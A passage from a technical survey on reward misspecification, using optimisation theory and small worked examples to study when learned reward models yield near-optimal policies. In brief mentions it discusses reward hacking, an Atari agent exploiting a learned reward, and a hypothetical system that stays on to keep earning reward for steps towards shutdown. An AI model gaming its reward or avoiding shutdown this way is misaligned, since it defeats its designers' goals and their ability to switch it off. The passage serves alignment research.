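| Setting | Human value | Proxy value |
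|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

The proxy is right about three of the four settings, yet maximising it causes the crash. With 20 switches there are about a million settings, so the permitted error rate would have to be below one in a million. With four settings, the best and second-best differ by 0.2, so going straight remains the only optimum if the uniform error is below 0.1, even if all four values are slightly wrong. The theorem's requirement limits how often the proxy is wrong, but not by how much.

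These results show that catastrophic proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the proxy in their proof as not "particularly natural". Estimating how likely such proxies are would require assumptions about which functions training tends to find. The theorem does show that no test based only on the frequency of large errors can exclude them. Cross and colleagues also note that the theorem depends on the sampling distribution having a density. If the test always includes b, a proxy that passes must be accurate there, so the result again depends on coverage.

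### Errors that training never corrects

Collecting new data from each trained policy corrects only errors that lead the policy to choose overrated actions. This would correct the error in any single model of the moving-error example, because the policy answers n, labellers mark the answer as wrong, and the next model can learn from it. But if the reward model underrates the best action, the policy avoids that action and the new data never reveals the mistake.

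Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, give a small example in which this goes on forever. The task has two steps, each with a choice between actions a_1 and a_2. The learner sees only the total reward at the end and has to work out how much each step contributed. It considers two candidate reward functions, one of which is true. In both, the first choice makes no difference.

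| | First step | Second step, a_1 | Second step, a_2 | Total with a_1 | Total with a_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Alternative | 0 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.39 |

If the learner has taken only a_2 at the second step, every total it has seen is 0.39, which both candidates fit perfectly. If the fitting procedure selects the alternative, a_2 looks better than a_1, so the learner takes a_2 again and gains no new information. Chen and colleagues prove that this cycle continues even when the learner uses a standard exploration algorithm that favours actions whose value might still be high. The algorithm treats the fitted rewards as observations, and these give it no reason to try a_1. The regret stays at 0.01 however long training lasts.

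Every policy in this problem earns between 0.39 and 0.40, so a regret of 0.01 means the learner ends up with the worst one. Yet the average error in its predicted totals is exactly zero on all the data it ever collects. This result assumes the worst case, in which the fitting procedure always breaks the tie between the two candidates in favour of the wrong one. A single trial of a_1 would reveal a total of 0.40 and rule out the wrong candidate.

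Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by choosing the reward function and the value estimates together, favouring combinations that fit the data and predict a high return. The predicted return is 0.40 under the true reward and 0.39 under the alternative, so once the data has ruled out inflated value estimates, the learner selects the true reward and tries a_1. The number of episodes their method needs grows with the environment's *coverability*, which is the coverage coefficient under the best possible data distribution.

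### Differences that do no harm

In other respects, uniform convergence to R is more than is necessary. The constant for each prompt that comparisons leave open, for example, can be large without affecting the optimal policies. Skalse and colleagues, in *STARC*, list all the changes to a reward function that preserve the ranking of policies in a given environment:

- *Positive rescaling* multiplies every reward by the same positive number, and therefore every return as well.
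- *Potential shaping* picks a number Φ(s) for each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′.
- *Redistribution over next states* changes how an action's reward depends on the state that follows, but keeps its expected value the same. It makes no difference to a reward written as R(s, a).

Potential shaping is harmless because the added terms cancel along a trajectory. The step into a state adds its potential, and the next step subtracts it with the same discount. Only −Φ(s_0) remains, which depends on the starting state but not on the policy. Adding a constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt is the one-step case. Rescaling is harmless only when the policy maximises the reward alone. If training adds a penalty for drifting from a starting model, multiplying the reward by 10 makes the penalty count for a tenth as much.

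Berge's theorem therefore applies if some rescaled and shaped version of each R_n converges uniformly to R, because that version has the same optimal policies as R_n. For example, if R_n = nR and R is not zero everywhere, the uniform error grows without limit, but every R_n has the same optimal policies as R.

Ignoring harmless differences can also improve learning. *Pointwise or Pairwise* considers numerical ratings that are shifted by a different offset for each prompt, perhaps because raters are stricter on some prompts than on others. If the reward model can't represent these offsets, fitting the ratings directly may leave an error that more data doesn't remove. Fitting the differences between ratings of responses to the same prompt cancels the offsets. The paper constructs a case in which fitting the ratings directly fails, while the regret from fitting the differences shrinks roughly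 as 1/√N, where N is the number of ratings.

### Measuring the distance between rewards

Skalse and colleagues use these equivalences to define the STARC metrics, a family of distances between reward functions. The calculation replaces each reward function with a standard representative of its class, which removes shaping and redistribution. It then divides each representative by its size to remove the scale, and measures the distance between the results. For a single prompt, one can write each reward function's scores for the responses as a vector, subtract the average score from each entry, divide the result by its Euclidean length, and take half the Euclidean distance between the two final vectors.

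A distance of 0 means the two rewards rank all policies in the same order, and 1 means they rank them in the opposite order. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) places unrelated rewards at about 0.5, although under the single-prompt formula above, two perpendicular lists are 1/√2, or about 0.71, apart. By that formula, the railway proxy is 0.75 away from the human values, even though it is right about three of the four settings. In the running example with responses A, B and C, the distance is 0.04 at n = 10 and 0.004 at n = 100.

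Two theorems connect these distances to regret. If R_n prefers one policy to another, then moving to the preferred policy lowers the true return by at most

U · (max J_R − min J_R) · d(R, R_n),

where d is the STARC distance and U is a constant for the environment and the chosen metric. So if d tends to zero, regret does too. Dividing by the range of true returns also makes the result meaningful in cases like the two-step task above, where a loss of 0.01 is the whole range. The second theorem is a lower bound of the same form with a smaller constant: for some pair of policies, the loss is at least that large. Any other distance with both properties agrees with the STARC metrics up to constant factors.

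The lower bound concerns arbitrary pairs of policies, not just optimal ones. At n = 10 in the running example, the two rewards are hackable, so the distance is positive, yet the learned optimum has no regret. A small STARC distance is therefore sufficient but not necessary for good optima.

Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. Their metric had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, against 0.778 for EPIC, an earlier distance that removes shaping and scale but not redistribution. Using a different norm raised their metric's correlation to 0.873.

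These metrics don't remove the need for coverage. In large problems, developers have to estimate the distance from samples, so the result depends on where the samples come from. In the moving-error example at n = 20, a version that weights errors by the data distribution gives a distance of about 0.001, although the regret is 1. The theorems still hold on a finite set with positive weights, but the constant U can become huge when some weights are tiny. Sampling noise can also distort the estimate. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated the distance between a reward and a shaped version of itself, using a variant that runs from 0 to 2. The true distance is 0, but the estimate was about 0.9. The estimates still ranked the four alternative rewards in the expected order, from the shaped version to the exact negative (about 1.7).

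## How close is close enough, and does the answer hold across environments?

Upper hemicontinuity guarantees that, in each environment, some level of reward error is small enough to keep learned optima close to true ones. For a single finite problem, the gap in action values gives that level. But learned optima don't approach true ones at a common rate across environments. Suppose an action is a number a between −1 and 1 with true reward −|a|^k, so the best action is 0. A learned reward with uniform error e can have its optimum as far away as (2e)^(1/k). For e = 0.00005, that distance is 0.01 if k = 2, 0.1 if k = 4 and 0.63 if k = 20.

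The regret is at most 0.0001 in all three cases because the bound depends only on e and γ. But in some environments, the best policy outperforms the worst by only that much.

### Rewarding the means instead of the end

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) constructs a family of environments in which a common kind of slight error has this effect. The paper distinguishes terminal goals, which people want for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which people want as a means to something else. A learned reward often gives some credit to instrumental goals.

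Each environment in the family has three states and two actions, "stay" and "move".

| State | True reward | "Stay" leads to | "Move" leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | Common state | Instrumental goal with probability ε, otherwise common state |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | Instrumental goal | Terminal goal |
| Terminal goal | M | Common state | Common state |

The designers want the highest average reward per step over the long run, without discounting. If M is greater than 1, the best policy is to move at every step. A round trip then takes an average of 1/ε steps in the common state, plus one in each of the other two states, and earns M − 1. With M = 20 and ε = 1/15, that is a reward of 19 in an average of 17 steps, or about 1.12 per step. The worst policy is to move to the instrumental goal and stay there, earning −1 per step.

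The value V(s) of a state is the total future reward, above the long-run average, that an optimal agent can expect from there. If we set the value of the common state to zero, then for M = 20 and ε = 1/15 the instrumental goal has a value of 16.8 and the terminal goal 18.9. The instrumental goal costs 1 to visit but has excellent prospects. Marklund and colleagues study proxies that mix the true reward with this value:

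R_β(s) = (1 − β)R(s) + βV(s).

They call β the degree of conflation. Adding a constant to the proxy or multiplying it by a positive number doesn't change β.

At β = 0.1, the proxy reward is 0.78 at the instrumental goal and 19.89 at the terminal goal. Staying at the instrumental goal earns 0.78 per step and the round trip earns 1.22, so the best policy is still optimal under the proxy. At β = 0.15, staying earns 1.66 and the round trip earns 1.26, so the worst policy is optimal under the proxy. No intermediate policy becomes optimal as β rises from 0.1 to 0.15.

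### A threshold that tends to zero

The formulas in the paper determine exactly where the switch occurs. Staying at the instrumental goal wins when its proxy reward exceeds ε/(1 + ε) times that of the terminal goal, both measured relative to the common state. Substituting the rewards and values and solving for β gives

β = (1 + ε + εM) / [1 + ε + (M − 1)(1 + ε + ε²)/(1 + 2ε)].

For large M and small ε, this is approximately ε + 1/M. The values in the table are calculated from this model, not measured in experiments. Adding a constant to the proxy is harmless, so the uniform error is measured using the constant that makes it smallest.

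| M | ε | Best average reward | β at the switch | Uniform error at the switch | Error as a share of the reward range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1/15 | 1.12 | 0.126 | 1.19 | 5.7% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.020 | 1.00 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 | 0.10 | 0.0011 | 0.55 | 0.055% |

Theorem 1 of the paper shows that, in general, for any fixed degree of conflation above zero, if M is large enough and ε small enough, every policy that maximises a proxy with at least that degree earns −1 per step. The proof uses loose constants. For β = 0.01 it requires ε below 0.0033 and M above 90,000, but at ε = 0.003 the formula above puts the switch at M ≈ 144.

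The threshold approaches zero only if M grows without limit and ε also tends to zero. With ε fixed at 1/15, raising M lowers the threshold only to about 0.07. With M fixed at 20, shrinking ε lowers it only to 0.05.

Theorem 1 is compatible with upper hemicontinuity because the two results put their quantifiers in different orders. Each environment in the family has a positive threshold for β below which the proxy's optimum is exactly right, but that threshold can be arbitrarily small. Any positive β is therefore enough conflation to make the worst policy optimal under the proxy in some environment. So a developer can't certify a level of conflation as harmless without knowing something about the environment.

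The polytope picture explains the sensitivity. A policy's long-run shares of time in the three states correspond to a point in a triangle. The corners represent always staying in the common state, always staying at the instrumental goal, and repeatedly making the round trip. The round trip spends 1 step in 17 at the terminal goal when ε = 1/15, but only 1 in 10,002 when ε = 0.0001. As ε shrinks, its corner moves towards the edge between the other two, so a smaller tilt of the reward can make another corner optimal. In the plane of the triangle, the critical tilt is about 5.6° for the first row of the table and 0.055° for the last.

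However, the uniform error at the switch doesn't tend to zero. Changing the reward by at most e changes any policy's average reward by at most e, so regret can't exceed 2e. The worst policy has a regret of more than 1 whenever the round trip is worthwhile, so it can become optimal only if the uniform error is above 0.5. In the last row of the table, the regret is 1.0999 and the bound is 1.1001.

Only the error relative to the scale of the rewards shrinks. If we divide all rewards in the last row by 1,001, so that they span a range of 1, the uniform error at the switch is 0.00055 and the regret is 0.0011. Both numbers are small, but the regret is the entire difference between the best and worst average rewards. A discount factor near 1 can cause similar sensitivity.

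### The same reward in a new environment

The STARC distances express regret as a share of the range of returns, which deals with the problem of scale. But both the distance and the constant in its regret bound depend on the environment, so a reward function that is close to the true one in training may be far from it in deployment.

In inverse reinforcement learning, a developer infers a reward function from demonstrated behaviour. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that reward functions that fit the behaviour equally well can be at distance 1, the maximum, once the transition probabilities change. This applies if the behaviour leaves potential shaping and redistribution over next states undetermined. Changing the discount factor has the same effect in all but trivial environments.

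Suppose an action leads to state X or state Y with equal probability. A reward of 0 in both states has the same expected value as a reward of 10 in X and −10 in Y. If the action leads to X 90% of the time in a new environment, the first reward function still gives it an expected reward of 0, but the second gives it 8.

EPIC ignores the environment by design when measuring the distance between reward functions, but Skalse and colleagues prove that this distance bounds worst-case regret neither from above nor from below. They recommend calculating the distance with the transition probabilities of the environment in which the developer wants to evaluate the reward. That requires access to the environment, or at least samples from it.

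### Converging to the wrong reward

So far we have treated β as a number that developers might reduce by collecting more data. Marklund and colleagues also show how more data can lead to β = 1, where the learned reward is the value function.

The cause is a mismatch between how people compare short clips of behaviour and how the reward model scores those clips. The usual score is the sum of the rewards in the clip. But people also care about where a clip leads. Someone who wants an agent to find treasure may prefer a clip that ends near the treasure to one that ends far away, even if neither contains any reward. Marklund and colleagues model such a person with the *bootstrapped return*, which is the reward collected during the clip plus the value of its final state.

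Consider two clips of one step each, from the same state s_0 to states s_1 and s_2. The person chooses the first with probability

σ(R(s_0) + V(s_1) − R(s_0) − V(s_2)) = σ(V(s_1) − V(s_2)).

The reward of the shared starting state cancels. It also cancels in the fitted model, where the probability is σ(R̂(s_1) − R̂(s_2)) and R̂ is the learned reward. With unlimited data the two probabilities must agree, so R̂ − V is the same at s_1 and s_2. If chains of such comparisons link all the states, R̂ equals V plus a constant. This is Theorem 2 of the paper.

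Theorem 3 applies the result to the three-state example. If M > (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), every policy that maximises the learned reward is the worst policy. For ε = 1/15 the condition is M > 1.08, and M must exceed 1 for the terminal goal to be worth pursuing. With M = 20, the learned reward is 16.8 per step for staying at the instrumental goal and about 2.1 for the round trip.

Berge's theorem still applies to this sequence of learned rewards, but with V as the limit instead of R. The optimal policies for the learned rewards converge to the optimal policy for V, which is the worst policy under R. More data of the same kind makes this outcome more certain. It also makes the reward model look better on a test set, since in the limit the model predicts the probability of every choice exactly. But the model's uniform error relative to R tends to about 9.4, even with the most favourable constant.

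Longer clips contain more actual reward, so the learned reward becomes a mixture of R and V instead of V alone. By Theorem 1, a small share of V can still cause the worst behaviour in some environments.

Marklund and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which something similar happened to agents that learned to play Atari games from learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge* the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but the trained agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also describe a hypothetical system whose designers want it to shut down. If the learned reward is given for steps towards shutting down, the system may collect more of it by staying on and repeating those steps.

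They argue that an environment is vulnerable when it has both high-reward states that the agent can't visit often and low-reward states with good prospects that it can visit often. They prove this only for the three-state example, and acknowledge that real learned rewards are unlikely to be exact mixtures of reward and value.

A different model of choice can correct the mistake. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose fitting a reward function and a value function together, scoring each clip by its bootstrapped return. They prove that if people's preferences between clips agree with their preferences about how the future will unfold, any pair of functions that represents those preferences contains a correct reward function. People's beliefs about the environment can be wrong, because the value function absorbs the errors. The method also works if people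 judge clips only by the rewards in them, since the value function can then be zero everywhere.

This works only if the comparisons are informative enough. A clip that goes from s to s′ scores R(s) + V(s′), and a clip of length zero consisting only of s′ scores V(s′), so comparing the two gives R(s). Comparing one-step clips from the same starting state gives only differences in V, because R(s) cancels. Without further assumptions about how people form their values, no choice model can recover R from those comparisons.

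An improved model of human choice will still be imperfect. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that small, adversarially chosen biases in behaviour can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. It also identifies assumptions under which the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the human model, so improving the human model brings the learned reward closer to the true one.

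### How much must a proxy convey?

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues ask how much information about the true reward a proxy needs if a very capable agent will maximise it. Their model has a countable set of outcomes, each with a true reward between −1 and 1. The designer supplies the proxy before anyone knows which outcomes the environment makes possible. The agent then learns the environment completely and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

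Marklund and colleagues call an expected reward catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold v, which they choose between two baselines. The first is the best expected reward from a policy chosen with no information about the environment or the designer's preferences. For instance, a robot controlled by a random neural network would probably just fall over. The second is the expected reward when a fully informed agent maximises a proxy unrelated to the designer's preferences. They expect this to be far worse, because the agent would competently rearrange the world for an arbitrary purpose.

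Let b be the lower baseline plus half the standard deviation of the reward obtained there. The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which a fully informed agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments that may turn out to be real. Let p be the attainability of the most attainable outcome. Their main theorem states that a proxy that keeps the agent's expected reward at v or above must carry at least

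(1/p) · [ v log₂(v/b) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − b)) ]

bits of information about the true reward.

The factor 1/p arises because the designer has to plan for every environment. In a simplified version, the outcomes fall into 1/p groups, and only one group will be attainable. The agent picks the outcome with the highest proxy reward in that group. Since the designer doesn't know which group it will be, the proxy has to rank a safe outcome first in most of them. The expression in square brackets is roughly the information needed per group.

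For example, if v = 0.5 and b = 0.001, the bracket is about 4 bits. The proxy then needs about 4 million bits if p is one in a million, and about 4 trillion if p is one in a trillion. A choice between two responses conveys at most one bit, so the first case would take at least 4 million comparisons if they were the only source of information. Marklund and colleagues imagine a much larger case, a coding agent that runs the software for a power grid, where describing a single outcome might take terabytes and a full contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes.

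This doesn't contradict the regret bound, which holds for any proxy that is accurate at every outcome. The theorem shows how hard such accuracy can be to achieve when each outcome's reward has to be learned separately.

That last condition is the main weakness of the result. The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning one reveals nothing about the others. An extension allows for known groups of outcomes that share the same reward. The requirement then depends on the attainability of each whole group, which may be much higher than that of a single outcome. Marklund and colleagues argue that this kind of generalisation would probably not help much, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments.

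But p is the attainability of the *most* attainable group. Suppose one group contains every outcome in which the agent switches itself off and people run the grid as before. The agent can probably bring about one of these outcomes in any environment, so p would be close to 1 and the bound would fall to about 4 bits in the example above. The theorem would then no longer show that a safe proxy is prohibitively hard to specify, though a low bound doesn't prove that it is easy.

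### Limiting the agent

The theorem applies only to an agent that knows its environment completely. At the other extreme, an agent that knows nothing can follow the best uninformed policy, which is above the safety threshold without any proxy. The theorem doesn't establish how the required information grows between these extremes.

Marklund and colleagues address intermediate capability with a separate result they call Goldilocks' Law. The agent starts with an even mixture of the best uninformed policies and shifts probability towards those with a higher proxy return, subject to a penalty for moving away from the starting mixture. The probability of each policy is proportional to its starting probability times e^(λf), where f is its proxy return and λ measures optimisation pressure. At λ = 0 the agent ignores the proxy, and as λ grows it approaches fully maximising the proxy over those policies.

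They prove that for any positive limit on information, however small, some proxy within that limit and some λ > 0 give a higher expected true reward than the uninformed baseline. The only condition is that the starting policies sometimes differ in true return. The proof uses a proxy made of a weak copy of the true reward plus independent noise. The noise doesn't favour bad policies over good ones on average, so the first small increase in λ raises the expected true return. The theorem doesn't give a way to find a suitable λ or the size of the gain, which may be tiny when there is very little information.

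### If capability grows while the reward model improves

Berge's theorem covers a sequence of improving reward models for a fixed problem. If the problem also changes, a shrinking error may not be enough. In the three-state family, suppose version n of a system has conflation β = 1/n but operates in an environment with M = n² and ε = 1/n². The threshold is then about 2/n² for large n. Optimizing the proxy gives the best policy at n = 2 and the worst one at every n from 3 onwards, even though β tends to zero. If instead M = √n and ε = 1/√n, the threshold is about 2/√n, and β stays below it once n is large.

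A greater ability to search has a similar effect. In the earlier example, the reward model overrates each wrong response with probability 0.001, so an agent that can consider only 100 wrong responses has about a 10% chance of finding an overrated one. If the error rate falls tenfold but the agent can consider a hundred times as many wrong responses, the chance is about 63%. The expected number of exploitable errors is the error rate times the number of wrong responses considered, so it falls only if the error rate shrinks by a larger factor than the number of responses grows.

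Berge's theorem allows the feasible set to vary, but it requires the objective and the feasible set to approach a limiting problem. An agent whose options eventually level off could satisfy that condition, and the usual guarantees would then apply to the limiting problem. If its options keep expanding, there may be no limiting problem to which the theorem can apply.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) proposes that exploitation of flawed proxies gets worse as models become more capable. Its "Proxy Compression Hypothesis" attributes this to reward models giving the same score to very different behaviours, such as a valid proof and a fabricated one, combined with strong pressure to raise the score. The hypothesis is unproven, and it assumes that the reward model continues to score such behaviours the same. If a better reward model scores the valid proof higher, that opportunity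 for exploitation disappears.

The models in this section also leave out feedback during deployment. The large information requirement in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* comes partly from fixing the proxy before anyone knows which outcomes are attainable. If the designer can add information once the agent has learned its environment, the proxy no longer has to cover every other environment the agent might have faced. The lecture notes *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) give the example of King Midas, who might have kept his food and his daughter if the genie had asked whether he really meant everything he touched. This works only if the agent recognises when it is uncertain about the reward and asks before doing something irreversible.

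Marklund and colleagues mention another gap between their model and current practice. Developers usually stop training early and then deploy a system with fixed parameters, which doesn't explicitly maximise a reward while it runs. The researchers leave it to future work to determine whether such a system behaves as if it were maximising one.

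## What happens with unbounded choices, endless horizons or learned constraints?

In a discounted problem with finitely many states and actions and a fixed set of policies, all three hypotheses of Berge's theorem hold automatically. Compactness can fail when an agent's choices have no upper limit. The return can be discontinuous when training doesn't discount later rewards, and the feasible set can change discontinuously when a learned model determines which policies are permissible. In the first case, regret can still shrink to zero while behaviour moves ever further from the true optimum. In the other two, the learned optimum can lose all the achievable return, however small the model's error.

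### Choices without an upper limit

Let the choice be a number x ≥ 0, such as the amount of computation an agent spends on a task, with true reward

R(x) = 1 − x for x ≤ 1, and R(x) = 1 − 1/x for x > 1.

The only optimum is x = 0, with a reward of 1. The reward falls to 0 at x = 1 and then climbs back towards 1 without reaching it. Suppose the n-th reward model adds a triangular bump of height 2/n and width 1, centred at x = n. The peak scores 1 − 1/n + 2/n = 1 + 1/n, which is more than any other choice scores, so the only learned optimum is x = n.

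The uniform error is 2/n and the regret is 1/n, so both tend to zero, but the learned optimum moves steadily away from the true one. In a finite problem, policies whose regret tends to zero must approach the true optima. That argument relies on a convergent subsequence, which the sequence of choices 1, 2, 3, ... does not have.

The regret bound still holds because its proof doesn't use compactness. It guarantees that a learned optimum has a true reward of at least 1 − 2e, where e is the uniform error. With e = 0.01, the true reward is at least 0.98, so a learned optimum must lie between 0 and 0.02 or be at least 50.

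A cap on x restores compactness, but a high cap helps little in practice. If x can't exceed L, the best distant choice is L itself, with a reward of 1 − 1/L. The bound then keeps learned optima near 0 only if e is below 1/(2L), which is 0.0000005 for a cap of one million.

Feinberg, Kasyanov and Voorneveld (2013), in *Berge's Maximum Theorem for Noncompact Image Sets*, replace the compactness of the feasible sets with a condition on the objective called K-inf-compactness, which they state for minimisation. In terms of rewards, it requires that for any compact set K of parameters and any level λ, the pairs of a parameter in K and a feasible choice that scores at least λ form a compact set. The conclusions of Berge's theorem then hold if the objective is also continuous, the feasible correspondence is lower hemicontinuous and the parameters come from a metric space.

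*Continuity of Parametric Optima for Possibly Discontinuous Functions and Noncompact Decision Sets* (Feinberg, Kasyanov and Kraemer, 2021) gives an equivalent condition for sequences. Whenever R_n tends to R and each choice x_n scores at least some fixed level under R_n, some subsequence of the x_n must converge to a feasible choice. Choices can therefore go to infinity only if their scores fall without limit. The bump example violates this condition because x_n = n always scores above 1.

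The 2021 paper applies the theory to a shop that can order any quantity of stock. Large orders are expensive, so the orders that cost at most a given amount lie in a bounded range. A fixed charge for placing any order makes the cost jump at zero, so it isn't continuous in the order size. The lowest expected cost over any finite number of periods still varies continuously with the current stock. The proof requires only that if some order keeps the cost below a given level, then at every nearby stock level some order, possibly a different one, also does.

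Regret can grow without limit even when the high-scoring choices form a compact set under each reward function separately. The same paper gives a counterexample from Luque-Vásquez and Hernández-Lerma, translated here into rewards. Let the true reward be −1 − y for y ≥ 0, so that the best choice is y = 0. The n-th learned reward agrees with this up to y = n/2, then rises to 0 at y = n and falls again. The learned rewards converge to the true one at every fixed y, and each of them falls without limit as y grows. But the learned optimum is y = n, which has a true reward of −1 − n, so the regret is n. This is possible only because the convergence isn't uniform, as the error at y = n is n + 1.

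K-inf-compactness excludes every bounded reward on an unbounded set of choices, which limits its use for reward models. Every choice meets a low enough reward threshold, so the set of choices that meet it is unbounded, but the condition requires that set to be compact. Feinberg and Kasyanov (2014), in *Continuity of Minima*, give the example of the cost min(|x − y|, 1). The best choice is always y = x, which varies continuously with x, but K-inf-compactness fails because the cost never exceeds 1.

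They compare their theorem with a local version by Bonnans and Shapiro, whose condition applies only to near-optimal choices. There must be some level such that, for every parameter near the one of interest, the set of choices that do at least that well is non-empty and lies inside a compact set shared by all those parameters. In the example, when x is within 1/2 of zero, the choices with an objective value of at most 1/2 all lie between −1 and 1.

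When learned rewards converge uniformly, it is therefore enough that only choices in some compact set come close to the best true reward. Suppose the reward in the bump example climbed back towards 0.9 instead of 1. Once the uniform error e was below 0.05, every learned optimum would have a true reward above 0.9, and so would lie between 0 and 2e. The learned optima would then converge to the true one, even though x had no upper limit.

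### Rewards without discounting

Suppose that at each step an agent either stops, which earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, or continues, which earns 0. The n-th learned reward matches the true reward for stopping but assigns 1/n to continuing. Without discounting, an agent that continues k times and then stops has a learned return of 1 + k/n. An agent that never stops has an infinite learned return, so never stopping is optimal under every learned reward. Its true return is 0, so the regret is 1 for every n, although the uniform error tends to zero.

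One cause is that the same small error can add up over every step. The bound e_n/(1 − γ) on the change in return grows without limit as γ approaches 1. This doesn't happen in the average-reward problems in the previous section, because average reward divides the total by the number of steps.

The other cause is that the true return is no longer continuous in the policy. If the agent stops with probability q at each step, then for any positive q it eventually stops and its true return is 1. At q = 0 it never stops, and the return drops to 0.

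*Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (Lee and Ryu, 2025) describes a case where the jump occurs at the optimal policy. An agent can stay for a reward of 0 or leave and get a return of −1, so staying forever is optimal. An agent that leaves with probability 0.001 at each step behaves almost identically, but it is certain to leave eventually, so its return is −1. Policies can therefore approach the true optimum without reducing regret, the reverse of what happened with unbounded choices.

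Discounting fixes the stopping example. Continuing forever has a learned return of 1/(n(1 − γ)), while stopping at once has a return of 1. Stopping at once is therefore the learned optimum when 1/n is below 1 − γ, which first happens at n = 101 for γ = 0.99 and at n = 1,001 for γ = 0.999. The threshold 1 − γ shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1, so no single positive threshold works for every γ below 1.

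Lee and Ryu also point out that without discounting, optimal action values may not identify an optimal policy. In the stopping problem, continuing once and then stopping earns 1, just as stopping immediately does. Both actions therefore have the optimal value of 1 at every step, but a policy that always continues earns 0. With discounting, continuing once and then stopping is worth only γ, so the two actions' values differ by 1 − γ. This difference protects against small errors, but it shrinks to 0 as γ tends to 1.

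Lee and Ryu's analysis assumes that the positive rewards and the negative rewards each have a finite expected sum under every policy. The learned reward in the stopping example breaks this assumption. If both the true and the learned rewards satisfy it, a finite problem has a regret bound even at γ = 1. States that a policy keeps visiting forever must have an expected reward of zero, so errors can add up only over the steps before the policy settles into such states. There are finitely many deterministic policies, and each takes a finite expected number of these steps. If N is the largest of these expected numbers, a deterministic policy that maximises the learned return has a regret of at most 2Ne_n, by the same argument as before.

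This matters for language models because, as Lee and Ryu note, recent work trains them without discounting, both in RLHF and in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check scores the final answer. The model usually receives a single reward at the end of the response, so the returns are finite. An error in that reward counts only once, so the regret is at most 2e_n however long the response is.

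A learned reward for every token or reasoning step is more vulnerable. If a response can have at most T steps, the return is continuous again, but the bound on regret becomes 2Te_n. With 100,000 steps, the error e_n must be below 0.000005 to keep the bound below 1. In the stopping problem, a limit on the number of steps happens to remove the regret for n ≥ 2, because the agent only wastes time by continuing until the last permitted step and then stops.

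Excluding policies that give any action zero probability also restores continuity. Lee and Ryu prove that the return is continuous on the set of policies that give every action a positive probability, as neural networks with a softmax output layer do. But this set isn't closed, because positive probabilities can tend to zero. For one of their algorithms, they require every action to have a fixed minimum probability α, which also makes the set compact.

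With this requirement, the learned optimum in the stopping problem stops with probability α at each step. At α = 0.001, it continues 999 times on average before stopping, but its regret is zero. In the problem where the agent should stay forever, the requirement makes it leave eventually and lose 1. Lee and Ryu show that non-negative rewards rule out such a loss, in the sense that policies giving every action positive probability come arbitrarily close to the best return.

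### Constraints that a model has learned

Developers can also handle harm or expense separately from the reward. They might train one model to predict reward and another to predict cost, then maximise predicted reward while keeping expected cost within a budget. The feasible set then changes with the learned cost model.

Suppose a policy takes a useful action with probability p and otherwise does nothing. In both reward models, the reward is 1 for the action and 0 for doing nothing. The true cost of the action is 0, but its cost in the n-th cost model is 1/n. With a budget of 0, the true constraint allows every p from 0 to 1, so the best policy is p = 1. The learned constraint is p/n ≤ 0, which allows only p = 0. The expected reward is therefore 0 instead of 1 for every n, even though the learned cost converges uniformly to the true cost.

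The feasible set here is {0} for every n but becomes the interval from 0 to 1 in the limit. Lower hemicontinuity therefore fails, as it did for the exploding feasible set in the example based on Torres, and the best value jumps from 0 to 1.

The theorem doesn't require the whole feasible set to be lower hemicontinuous. Bonnans and Shapiro's version requires only that nearby problems have feasible choices close to the original problem's set of optimal choices. Feinberg and Kasyanov show that if the objective is continuous and the feasible sets are compact and upper hemicontinuous, this weaker condition holds exactly when the set of maximisers is upper hemicontinuous. If the action in the example had a reward of −1, the feasible set would still jump, but this would cause no loss because p = 0 would be optimal throughout.

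An error in the cost model is more dangerous than an error in the budget. *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (2025), a set of lecture notes, proves that if the constraints are linear and only their right-hand sides vary, the feasible set is lower hemicontinuous wherever it is non-empty. Changing the coefficients can break this. Expected cost is linear in the occupancy measure, with the cost of each action as its coefficient, so an error in the budget changes only the right-hand side, while an error in the cost model changes the coefficients.

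A budget with some slack solves the problem. The table shows the best learned policy in the example for budgets of 0 and 0.01. Since the true return equals p, the regret is 1 − p.

| n | Learned cost of the action | Best p with budget 0 | Best p with budget 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0 | 1 |

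The general requirement is Slater's condition. For decision processes, *Continuous-time Markov Decision Processes with Finite-horizon Expected Total Cost Criteria* (2014) states it as a requirement that some policy keep every expected cost strictly below its budget. No policy can do this when the budget is 0 and costs are never negative.

Hota and Sundaram (2018), in *Controlling Human Utilization of Failure-Prone Systems via Taxes*, quote a general result from Hogan (1973). The feasible set is lower hemicontinuous if the constraint functions are continuous, they are convex in the choice, and a strictly feasible choice exists. For learned costs, there is a direct proof that also gives a rate.

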